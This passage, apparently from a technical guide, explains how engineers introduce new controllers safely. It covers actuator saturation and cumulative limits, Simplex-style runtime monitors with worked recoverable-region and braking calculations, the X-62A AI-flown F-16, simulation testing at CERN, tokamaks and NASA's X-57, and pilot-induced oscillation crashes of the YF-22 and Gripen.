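A controller saturates when the output it calculates exceeds its limit. With the heater capped at 1.5 kilowatts and the room at −5 °C, the tank cannot get above 55 °C. If the controller has an integral term, that term keeps growing during the shortfall. With the settings used earlier, an error of five degrees adds one percentage point a minute to the integral, or 120 points in two hours. When the room warms up, the heater stays at its cap long after the water has passed 60 °C, because the integral takes time to fall. Designers prevent this by freezing the integral while the output is at its cap.

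In an unstable aircraft, a tight cap on elevator travel can cause an accident. If the nose moves too far for the permitted travel to bring it back, the deviation keeps growing. Rate caps have a similar effect because they delay corrections. An elevator limited to 2 degrees per second takes 3 seconds to go from 3 degrees above neutral to 3 degrees below, and by then the aircraft may be swinging the other way.

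Saturation is especially dangerous when nobody knows about it. The FAA describes cases in which an autopilot worked normally for a long time at the limit of its authority without the crew realizing the danger. Ice on one wing or an uneven fuel load, for example, can make an aircraft tend to roll, and the autopilot uses more and more control to hold it level. If the autopilot then disconnects, the aircraft can roll suddenly, and some such cases have ended in loss of control. Under the heading "bark before bite", the FAA recommends an alert early enough for the pilot to take hold of the controls before the autopilot disconnects. The equivalent for a new controller on any plant is to display how much of its authority it is using.

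Tight limits also narrow the evidence from early use. A month of good results with the heater capped is weak evidence of how the controller would behave at 3 kilowatts, where each mistake heats the water faster. The FAA requires manufacturers either to show that an autopilot works in every configuration, manoeuvre and type of weather in which pilots may use it, or to write a restriction into the flight manual. The first limits on a new controller should leave it slightly more authority than it needs to do its job in easy conditions. Engineers can then use planned tests to try it in harder ones.

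### When small moves add up

A controller that is limited only in the size of each step can still make a large total change. Suppose a supervisory program may change a tank's temperature setpoint by at most 1 °C every ten minutes. In five hours it can raise the setpoint from 60 to 90 °C without breaking the rule. A limit measured from a fixed point, such as a permitted range of 55 to 65 °C, prevents this.

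In an aircraft, the total can build up through a second actuator. An autopilot may have little authority over the elevator but also control the trim. If it holds the elevator at its limit, the automatic trim responds to the sustained load by shifting the tail setting to take it over, which frees the elevator to move further. The FAA therefore has crews test the cumulative effect of a failure, including the effect of automatic trim. Boeing's MCAS, software that trimmed the 737 MAX nose-down, could likewise repeat its command after a pilot had corrected it.

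Trading programs can do the same thing within seconds. If an algorithm may send five orders a second of up to €10,000 each, it can buy €3 million of shares in a minute. A position limit of €200,000 would stop it after four seconds. But if a fault makes the algorithm buy and sell in turn, its position stays close to zero and the limit would not stop it. At a loss of €10 on each pair of orders, it would lose €1,500 a minute. ESMA therefore expects checks that include a limit on how often a strategy can execute automatically, as well as limits on single orders. Traders can also get round a limit by splitting a blocked order, and ESMA says that hard blocks should prevent this too.

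Changes to the software can add up in the same way. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can amount to a material change that nobody has tested. Engineers need to compare each version with the last one they tested in full, because every difference looks minor if they compare it only with the version before.

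## Taking control back automatically

The faster something else takes over from a faulty controller, the looser that controller's limits can be. A program can respond in a fraction of a second and, unlike a human operator, does not tire during a long night. Engineers therefore often add a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler program that checks the plant and the new controller and switches control to the fallback mode when a limit is near.

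### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed for installing new controllers on plants that are already running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) explain the need for it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* with a story from industry. A research department had raised the yield and quality of a process on a pilot plant, and using the improvement in the factory required only small software changes. But the line manager persuaded the company not to try, because the technician who wrote the factory's control programs had left and the last attempt to change them had shut the process down.

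The usual protection for critical computers makes upgrades even harder. Engineers run the same program on three computers and follow the majority. If they install a new version on one computer, the other two outvote it, so even a much better program has no effect. If they install it on two, it controls the plant even when a bug makes its output wrong. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

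Simplex avoids the paradox by allowing its two controllers to issue different commands. The new controller may perform better, but nobody has shown that it is safe, while the trusted controller is simple and well understood. The runtime monitor chooses between their commands by checking whether the plant is still in a safe condition. Engineers therefore don't have to understand how the new controller computes its commands, which is a large advantage when that controller is a neural network.

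The new controller can reach the actuators only through the trusted part of the software. The trusted part can also have priority on the processor, so a new program stuck in a loop cannot stop it from running. To install a new program, the system starts with a brief period of shadow running, in which it runs the new program alongside the old one on live data and records the new program's output without using it. Once the output has settled, the system switches the old program off and the new one on. Sha and colleagues expected engineers to run heavy checks on a new program at first, even if this slowed it down, and to remove some of them as the risk fell.

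Sha and colleagues demonstrated the method on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged at its lower end. They invited members of the audience to rewrite the control software while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse. The rod is an easy case, because engineers can write down its motion almost exactly and a simple controller is known to balance it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, applied the method to a process that deposits thin films on computer chips.

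### The recoverable region

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe. The states from which the trusted controller can do this make up the recoverable region. A state is the set of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, such as the rod's tilt and how fast the tilt is changing. The region depends on the plant and the trusted controller but not on the new controller, so engineers can calculate it once and reuse it for every upgrade to the new controller.

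Separate limits on each number are not enough. Suppose nothing can save the rod once it tilts past 12°. At 9° and motionless it may be easy to bring back, but at 9° and falling fast it may already be lost. Engineers often describe the region with an ellipsoid, which in two dimensions is an oval:

xᵀPx ≤ 1

Here x is the list of deviations from the desired state, and P is a table of numbers that sets the oval's size and shape. For a rod with tilt θ in degrees and rate of tilt ω in degrees per second, one possible choice gives

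θ²/100 + ω²/400 ≤ 1.

If the rod is at 6° and falling at 12° per second, the left side is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is inside the region. At 8° and 16° per second, the left side is 1.28, which is outside, even though a tilt of 8° is inside when the rod is still and a rate of 16° per second is inside when the rod is upright.

The ellipsoid must lie inside all the constraints. This one extends to a tilt of 10°, two degrees short of the limit. The constraints include the motor's maximum force, because the calculation is wrong for any state in which the trusted controller would need more.

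The region must also be invariant under the trusted controller, which means that once this controller takes over inside the region, the plant never leaves it. Without invariance, the monitor could switch at 9° and the rod could still pass 12° under the trusted controller. Suppose the trusted controller gives the rod an angular acceleration of −4θ − 2ω. If V stands for the left side of the inequality, its rate of change is

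dV/dt = 2θω/100 + 2ω(−4θ − 2ω)/400 = −ω²/100.

This is never positive, so V cannot grow and the rod cannot cross the boundary. The proof is rarely this simple for a real plant. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) criticize many papers for assuming a verified trusted controller and a correct switching rule, although the safety of the whole arrangement depends on both.

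At each check, the monitor computes every state the plant could reach before the next check under the new controller's command. If all of these states are in the recoverable region, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, it switches to the trusted controller.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, illustrate the rule with a ground rover whose trusted controller does nothing but brake as hard as it can. Suppose such a vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 m/s and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. To stop from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is

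10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m.

A monitor that switched at 10 m could be too late. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the new controller can accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle may reach 10.2 m/s before the next check. The distance it needs has three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at 10 m/s until the next check | 10 × 0.1 | 1.000 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.1² | 0.010 m |
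| Braking from 10.2 m/s | 10.2²/(2 × 5) | 10.404 m |
| Total | | 11.414 m |

The monitor therefore has to switch if the wall is less than about 11.4 m away at a check. If the distance is 11.5 m, the new controller keeps control for another tenth of a second. In the worst case, the vehicle is then moving at 10.2 m/s, 10.49 m from the wall. The monitor switches, and the vehicle stops about 9 cm short of it.

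The threshold changes with speed. At 5 m/s it is only 3.2 m, so a fixed threshold of 11.4 m would stop a slow vehicle far too early. It also depends on the brakes. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², the threshold must be 14 m. If it stays at 11.4 m, the vehicle could hit the wall at about 4.6 m/s. Brakes that take 0.2 seconds to respond would add another 2 m to the threshold.

### Giving control back

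In the traditional Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the trusted controller keeps control permanently after a switch. This is safe, but it ends the trial at the new controller's first mistake. If the monitor returned control as soon as the plant was back inside the region, the two controllers might alternate many times a second. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced a pendulum with a neural network and let the network resume control only when xᵀPx had fallen below 0.1, which defines an inner ellipsoid about a third as wide as the full one. Phan and colleagues propose simulating the new controller for a number of steps and returning control only if it would not cause another switch during those steps.

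A monitor that keeps correcting a controller can hide how bad the controller is. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the trusted controller's command replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. When the researchers tested these networks from 1,000 starting positions, every run contained an unrecoverable command. In the other version, the training penalised the network for its own unrecoverable commands, and no test run contained one. Each intervention in a trial should therefore count against the new controller, even if the plant was never in danger.

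### The X-62A and its safety trips

The US Air Force's X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that the aircraft's monitor dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a safety trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Experiments have to stay in a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). This margin gives the safety pilot room to recover.

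After a trip, the aircraft returns to the ordinary F-16 flight controls, which are independent of the experimental computers. The safety pilot sits in the back seat and can also disconnect the experiment at any time. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) reported that only three people were qualified as safety pilots. In Simplex terms, the trusted controller is the F-16's flight control system together with a trained pilot, who is already watching when a trip occurs, whereas drivers of automated cars are often less prepared to take over.

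In 2022 the Air Force gave the aircraft new computers that could run AI programs from different developers, but did not change the safety trips. Test crews first checked that the F-16 controls and the automatic disconnection still worked. In December, AI agents flew the aircraft for the first time. Several came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, uses dogfighting as a test problem for AI pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights that month, while officials told Breaking Defense there were about 14. Four organisations supplied algorithms for the ACE flights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The ACE agents flew against simulated opponents. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but said there were some differences from the simulation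 results.

Engineers could change the software quickly because their main evidence of safety concerned the monitor and the F-16 controls, which stayed the same. They could swap one developer's algorithm for another's in minutes. The laboratory's own team updated its agents with data from a flight and flew them again within hours, which an official credited to the design of the safety trips. Over 21 flights, the ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). This would have been impossible if the team had needed to retest each version as thoroughly as a conventional flight control program.

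In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. Kohler doesn't report how many automatic trips occurred, so it is hard to tell how often the AI came close to a limit.

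The test school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every one of these flights had been rated "low risk", which in flight testing means that the test adds no risk beyond that of flying an F-16 normally. Gray called the AI agents "completely unproven robots", so the rating rested on safety trips that had protected the aircraft for more than two decades. But he found the trips disconcerting, because for a moment the aircraft still seems to be getting into trouble before it slowly recovers.

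The rating would not carry over to an aircraft with a new monitor or no pilot. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force has since begun piloted flights of other F-16s modified for AI. On the X-62A itself, an AI agent has used live infrared data to intercept a real jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Limits on speed, load and altitude protect the aircraft in such a test, but an agent could stay within them all and still intercept the wrong jet, so rules about the task itself need a separate check. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how the test school also tried out added safety rules in April 2026, meant to keep an AI agent within limits set by its users.

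### False trips

A false trip is a switch to the fallback when the plant is in no danger. Adding limits makes false trips more likely. If each of 200 limits tripped falsely once in 1,000 flight hours, the aircraft would have a false trip about every five hours. Each false trip interrupts the work and forces a change of mode, and operators who get too many may turn the monitor off.

One remedy is to switch only after two bad readings in a row, so that a single glitch has no effect, but this lengthens the delay before the switch. In the wall example, the new controller could then accelerate for 0.2 seconds, and the threshold would rise from 11.4 to 12.9 m.

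Engineers can also test the monitor without letting it act. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 flight test of an automatic formation-flying controller in which the collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have stepped in. The safety pilot was responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. Shadow running the monitor in this way lets engineers count false trips before any can disturb a flight.

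A gentler intervention makes a false trip less costly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that takes control gradually. They tested it on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of an untrusted program. The command that reaches the aircraft is a mixture:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

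Here h is the margin left before the aircraft leaves the recoverable region, and β sets how late the backup takes over. With β = 1, the backup's share is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and 100% at the boundary. The backup manoeuvre was a 180° turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from forbidden airspace.

In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and load. Singletary and colleagues count every test as a success, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits. It exceeded the load limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g, because the monitor capped only the load it commanded and the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the modeled one. Near the lowest permitted altitude, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A more forceful backup would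 have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, and the flights support the method, but an AI agent might find different weaknesses.

### Regions that are too cautious

Engineers can rarely calculate the recoverable region exactly, so they use methods that leave out some safe states to avoid including unsafe ones. If the region is much too small, the trusted controller is in control most of the time and the trial produces little evidence about the new one. Singletary and colleagues noticed some of this on the X-62A, where the monitor began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor.

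Maderbacher and colleagues extend the region while the plant is running. In their simplest example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, but the first calculation proves recovery only between −1 and 2. When the new controller issues a command that would take the quantity to 4, the program finds that the trusted controller could recover from there, so it adds these states to the region and allows the command. From 6, the trusted controller would overshoot the limit of 8, so the program searches for a short series of commands that avoids this and adds it to the trusted controller. After another such repair, the region reaches 8.

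The researchers also tested the method on simulated racing cars at the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first region took about 20 minutes to compute on a desktop computer. After that, an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds and an extension took less than a second. The car needed many extensions on its first lap, but the number settled at around 40 per lap. Trying to add larger blocks of states at once was somewhat counterproductive, because larger blocks are harder to prove safe. Over 15,000 control cycles, the trusted controller intervened 268 times with the largest blocks and 123 times with the smallest.

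Even one second is too long when the vehicle is near the wall, because it would travel about 10 m in that time. The trusted controller can take over while the computer finishes the proof, which can then be used the next time the new controller is in the same situation. Repairing the trusted controller takes much longer. Simulating ten laps with repairs took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making the repairs in simulation before the system goes into use.

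Extending the region at run time gives the new controller a larger operating envelope without a person deciding to allow it. The team relies on the proof instead, which is only as reliable as the model of the plant. On the X-62A, a slightly wrong model caused the small overshoots. A cautious team could let the program propose extensions during a run and have an engineer approve them afterwards.

### Faults that reach the monitor too

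A monitor that runs on the same computer as the new controller can fail with it. Separate computers solve this but add weight, cost and power consumption. Nesti and colleagues put the monitor and the controller on one chip and keep them apart with a hypervisor, a layer of software that gives each side its own processors, memory and devices. The new controller, a neural network, runs under Linux and has no direct connection to the motor or sensors of the pendulum it controls. The monitor and the trusted controller run under a small operating system with predictable timing. The monitor checks the pendulum's state every 2 milliseconds and also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. The slowest command took 3.98 milliseconds, almost the whole 4-millisecond control cycle.

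This isolation protects the monitor if the network crashes, runs late or is hacked, but not if a sensor gives bad readings. In the pendulum experiment, the trusted side reads the position sensors and passes the same readings to the network, so a faulty sensor would send wrong data to both, as the iced probe did on the X-31.

In the wall example, if the distance sensor reads 2 m too long, the monitor switches 2 m late even though its calculations are correct. In the worst case, the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The monitor needs a second source of information, preferably one that works on a different principle, such as a camera alongside a laser rangefinder. Faster checks and a better proof would not correct the bad reading. If the two sensors disagree, the safe response is usually to brake, so adding the second one causes more false trips.

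### An aviation standard

Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. They have had a standard for it since 2017, when the international standards organisation ASTM published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. This first edition, numbered F3269, covered unmanned aircraft and helped applicants gather evidence for aviation authorities that a monitor would keep a complex function within safe bounds. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) extended it to aircraft systems in general. Engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center helped write the paper *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), which explains the thinking behind the revision.

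Aircraft makers normally show that software is safe through how they design and test it. The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative for functions they cannot assure this way, including commercial products developed outside aerospace rules. Hobbs and colleagues explain the appeal with an estimate that testing an autonomous controller by traditional methods could take hundreds of billions of hours. A monitor removes the need for most of that testing only if engineers can assure the monitor, the trusted controller and the sensors both depend on.

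## Testing in simulation before first use

Engineers first test a new controller, its monitor and its fallback in simulation, where a mistake wastes time but does no damage. A simulator is a program that calculates how the plant would respond to each command. It can run thousands of cases, including failures too dangerous to try on a real machine. But it contains only what its makers knew about and chose to include, so engineers replace the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time.

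### From a model to the whole machine

| Test | What is real | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Nothing | A control rule that is unstable or too slow | Programming errors |
| Real software against a model | The program | Coding errors, wrong units, cases nobody handled | The computer's speed and connections |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The program and the computer that will run it, sometimes with other parts | Late commands, communication faults | The rest of the machine |
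| Full machine on the ground | Everything except working conditions | Reversed wiring, electrical interference between parts | The forces and airflow of real use |
| Flying simulator | The pilot, the motion and the danger | Handling problems that appear only under pressure | The new aircraft's own hardware |

For example, if the tank's thermometer is wired backwards, the controller will pass the first three tests because the simulated thermometer is wired correctly, but it will fail the fourth within minutes.

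Simulation makes it practical to test a controller across a wide range of conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) ran a controller for a fusion device through 1,024 simulated scenarios. With target currents below 300 kiloamperes (kA), it reached the desired state and held it to the end in nearly three quarters of the runs. Above 300 kA, it did so in only 28%, possibly because some of those targets are physically unreachable. Results like these suggest an initial operating envelope before the controller is used on the real device.

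A flying simulator is an aircraft, such as the X-62A, that can imitate the handling of another aircraft. The pilot flies at real speed near real ground, but if the engineers' model of the new aircraft is wrong, the simulator won't handle like the new aircraft.

Simulation, like other tests against a specification, rarely exposes a bad requirement. Smith's *Ground and Flight Testing of Digital Flight Control Systems* describes flight testing as the ultimate proof of a design, partly because it checks whether the requirements were valid.

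### CERN's cooling controller

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used 66 gigawatt-hours on cooling and ventilation in 2019. To reduce this, its engineers wrote a predictive controller for an air handling unit, the machine that heats, cools and circulates a building's air. At each step, the controller uses a model of the building and a weather forecast to plan the series of actions that will use the least energy while keeping the temperature in range. It carries out only the first action, then takes new measurements and calculates again.

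The calculation was too heavy for the programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs the unit's fans and dampers, so the engineers put it on a remote server. This added a communication link that could fail. Schofield (2023), in *Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control*, describes four tests:

1. The team ran the new controller directly against a simulated air handling unit. This simulation was more realistic than the simple model inside the controller. If the two had been identical, the controller would have passed even if both were wrong about the building.
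2. They added a logic controller like the one in the building, to test the communication and the changes to its program.
3. They put the new controller into shadow running on live data from the building.
4. They used live data to drive the simulation and let the new controller command the simulated unit. This closed the loop under the current weather and load without touching the real building.

The third test shows whether the controller can read real sensors and produce sensible commands, but not what those commands would do, because the old controls are still running the building. The fourth test gives some evidence of their effects, though the response to each command still comes from a model.

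In September 2023 the team put the new controller in charge of one of the building's two units. It was running less than two hours after work started. The old controls stayed in the logic controller as the fallback mode, with a bumpless switch in both directions. A watchdog, a small program, checks whether the remote controller is still working. The team kept the laboratory copy and tests every later change on it first.

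*Energy Consumption Optimisation using Advanced Control Algorithms* (Schofield, Ghawash and Blanco, 2023) reports that simulations of past periods had predicted energy savings of about 20%, but the unit's consumption fell by about 70% in roughly the first two weeks. The larger drop was welcome, but such a large mismatch does not show that the simulation was right. The two units affect each other, and temperatures had fallen since the switch. Consumption by both units together fell by about 35%, but the second unit had faulty dampers, which made it a poor comparison. The team settled on a cautious estimate of at least 20%.

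### A learned controller for a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center describe a neural network that controls the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

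The network learned entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The researchers took several steps to stop it from relying on errors in the simulator:

- They measured the delays and noise in TCV's sensors and the delays in its power supplies, and added them to the simulation.
- They varied uncertain properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, from run to run without telling the network the values. The network had to learn commands that worked across the whole range.
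- They ended a run with a heavy penalty if the plasma entered a condition that the simulator was known to represent badly, so the network learned to stay away.
- They discouraged coil currents near zero in some runs, because TCV's power supplies can get stuck there.

On the real machine, the standard controller formed the plasma, held it steady, and handed control to the network at a preset time. The network ran without any further tuning. In the first demonstration, it raised the current, stretched and moved the plasma, and then brought it back for a safe shutdown. The researchers wanted to keep the current within 5 kA and the plasma's edge within 2 cm of their targets. Typical errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm.

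Because of the handover, the network had a narrower task than running a whole experiment, and it started from a condition the researchers had reconstructed from earlier experiments. A TCV experiment also lasts only a second or two, so the result provides little evidence about long operation.

Later work has found limits to what better simulation scores can achieve. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, compared two newer networks on the task of holding a simple plasma shape:

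| Network | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Updated | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated, trained for more precision | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The network that was better in simulation was worse on the machine. Its advantage in simulation was 0.17 cm, but the updated network's error differed by 0.35 cm between simulation and reality, so the simulator was too inaccurate to rank the two networks. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. In another test, with a more complicated plasma shape, the network lost control 0.58 seconds after the handover.

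Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, tested learned magnetic control on an American tokamak. Their networks took over partway through an experiment, so that a failure would not spoil the research planned for the earlier part. In the first test, the network had control for 0.5 seconds while a separate fast stabiliser kept running. In the next, it had control for 3 seconds, and the team switched the stabiliser off partway through. The network kept the plasma centred, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall, partly because there was more heating than in the experiment used for training. The team then changed how the simulator represented temperature and density, and the next networks held the shape to within about 1.5 cm.

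A simulation can also model the plasma accurately but leave out another part of the system. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a network on TCV that only suggests coil currents, while conventional controllers apply them and keep the plasma stable. In simulation, the system responded to an alarm with a controlled early shutdown. On TCV the shutdown also began well, but the machine's protection system misclassified the rapid fall in current as a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. It then disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. A test with the actual protection system connected to a simulated plasma might have revealed this problem.

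### The X-57 on the ground

NASA's X-57 was a small propeller aircraft converted to electric motors. It never flew, and NASA began closing the project in June 2023 because fixing problems with the motors would have taken more time and money than remained. Its ground tests still show in unusual detail which faults each kind of test can find.

The X-57 team had planned to test the aircraft in its final form, but parts kept arriving late or needing a redesign. *X-57 Flight Systems Integration Path*, by McLaughlin, Vidyasagar and colleagues, reports that the team therefore used a build-up approach, testing in small steps from the safest condition to the most demanding. They first tested software on a development board, then ran a motor without a propeller in the laboratory, and finally ran the motors with propellers on the aircraft.

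An early laboratory test, run before the engineers had connected a motor, exposed a fault in the motor controller's safety logic. The controller was supposed to stop and wait if the voltage rose too high, but it began its startup sequence again as soon as the voltage returned to normal. Later, with a motor running, one method of switching the current made the motor speed up rapidly and respond poorly to commands to slow down, so the team stopped using that method.

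Other faults appeared only on the aircraft. The switch that armed the motors worked backwards. The motor controllers also shut down from excess current as the propellers approached 1,700 revolutions a minute, a speed the laboratory could not test because its safety limit was 1,500. Raising the switching frequency fixed the shutdowns but overheated the electronics, so the engineers varied the frequency with speed. A faulty formula for estimating motor speed had also gone unnoticed, because testing it required two controllers on one motor and the laboratory had only one.

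Some fixes did not transfer from the laboratory to the aircraft. When the motors were armed with battery power, the monitoring station lost its battery data, including temperatures that could have warned of a fire. The team reproduced the fault in a hardware-in-the-loop setup and traced it to electrical interference. Shielding the motor cables reduced the interference in the laboratory but increased it on the aircraft, where the shielding created a path to the airframe. Filters in the power lines worked in the test setup, and the engineers then designed larger ones for the more powerful aircraft.

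The X-57 team lacked an iron bird, a ground rig that connects an aircraft's systems without using flight hardware. The project had decided early that it did not need one because it expected to buy most parts ready-made. Without the rig, the engineers had to track down faults on the aircraft itself, and each change to a hazardous procedure needed three signatures. McLaughlin and colleagues believe an iron bird could have saved enough time and money for the X-57 to fly. They made this judgement in hindsight, and the rig would not necessarily have solved the motor problem that ended the project.

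### How a simulator misleads

Missing delays make a controller look more stable than it is. Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, give 45° as the typical phase margin for an unstable modern fighter. The phase margin is the extra lag, measured as part of a 360° cycle, that a control loop can tolerate before its late corrections start to feed an oscillation. If the critical frequency is one cycle per second, 45° is an eighth of a second. An extra delay of 0.05 seconds uses up

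0.05 × 360 = 18°.

If the simulator omits this delay, it will show a margin of 45° for an aircraft that really has 27°.

Actuators that reach their rate limit also add lag, but only during large, fast movements. Suppose a control surface can move at no more than 30° per second, and the command swings back and forth once a second:

| Commanded swing | Highest speed needed | Actual swing | Added lag |
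|---|---|---|---|
| ±4° | 25° per second | ±4° | None |
| ±10° | 63° per second | ±7.5° | 41° |
| ±15° | 94° per second | ±7.5° | 60° |

In the second row, the surface moves at full speed for half a second in each direction, covering 15°, or 7.5° either side of the middle. It turns back only after the command has reversed and returned to the surface's position. This lag uses up almost all of the 45° margin. In the third row no margin is left, although the surface moves no further than before.

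In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's late corrections keep the aircraft swinging. The National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) found that in severe cases the control surfaces had almost always been moving as fast as they could. The oscillation can start abruptly, because the aircraft handles normally until the surfaces reach that limit. The National Academies called this kind of onset "cliff-like".

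A relaxed pilot in a simulator may make only small movements, which keep the aircraft in the first row of the table and earn it a good rating. Close to a real runway, with the nose swinging, the same pilot may move the stick further and faster, which adds lag and makes the swing worse. Test crews therefore need to try abrupt, excessive movements on purpose, in a simulator that includes the actuators' real limits. Even then, simulation can miss handling faults, as NASA found with an F-18.

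### The YF-22 and the Gripen

The YF-22, the prototype of the American F-22 fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in California on 25 April 1992. It began pitching up and down about 40 feet above the runway, landed hard with its wheels up and slid about 8,000 feet, according to 1001crash's *F-22 prototype crashes due to Pilot Induced Oscillations*. The pilot was not seriously hurt. Dornheim (1992) reported in *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* that Air Force investigators found the aircraft had been in a condition very prone to pilot-induced oscillation.

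The prototype had been flying since 1990, so neither simulation nor earlier flights had kept it out of that condition. The finding does not show whether the simulators had represented the condition wrongly, which would call for a better model, or whether nobody had tried it with large enough stick movements, which would call for a better choice of tests.

In February 1989 the first prototype of Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen, an unstable fighter, began to oscillate while landing and was destroyed. It was only the aircraft's sixth flight, so nearly everything its manufacturer, Saab, knew about its handling near the ground came from simulation, which had not led the company to delay the flight. After the crash, Saab changed the control software and tested the changes in an American flying simulator, a modified T-33 jet, before the Gripen flew again. A second Gripen later crashed in a similar way.

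In August 1993 another Gripen went out of control during a display over Stockholm after its pilot made large, rapid stick movements. The pilot ejected. According to the Swedish investigators, Saab and the government's procurement agency had known that such movements could cause a growing oscillation, but considered it so unlikely that they did not warn pilots. This time the hazard had been identified through analysis, and the mistake was in judging how a pilot would behave. Rundqwist and colleagues describe Saab's later work on limiters that compensate for the lag when the control surfaces reach their rate limits.

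Others besides Saab had this trouble. AGARD, then NATO's aerospace research group, observed that the power and responsiveness of modern control systems make new aircraft prone to unexpected oscillations of this kind.

### Judging a simulator

Engineers can usually adjust a simulator to match past tests, but predicting the next test is harder and more informative. Before each real test, they should write down the predicted result and how large an error they will accept. If the result falls outside that tolerance, they stop, find the reason, correct the model and make a new prediction. Fusion researchers call such trials predict-first experiments. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes their use in studying how to shut a plasma down.

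The tolerance should depend on how wrong the model can be before a plan becomes unsafe. The aircraft used earlier to calculate limits can serve as an example. At 1.5 times its original speed, the model says that each degree of elevator adds 0.45 g. With the elevator stopped at 3 degrees, the worst load is

1 + 3 × 0.45 = 2.35 g,

and the structure is good for 2.5 g. The load would reach 2.5 g if each degree really added 0.5 g, 11% more than predicted. A tolerance of 15% would let a dangerous model pass, so the engineers choose 5%.

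The engineers first test at 1.2 times the original speed, where the model predicts 0.288 g per degree. The aircraft responds with 0.31 g per degree, nearly 8% more. Nothing has gone wrong on the flight, and if the error stays at 8%, the worst load at the higher speed will be 2.45 g, just within the limit. But the error may grow with speed, so they stop there.

Engineers should not simply raise one number in the model until it matches 0.31 g, because the model would then fit this test without explaining the error, and the test could no longer count as independent evidence. The corrected model has to predict the result of a new test. Engineers should also compare the model's predictions with the measurements throughout each test, because two errors can cancel out in the final figure.

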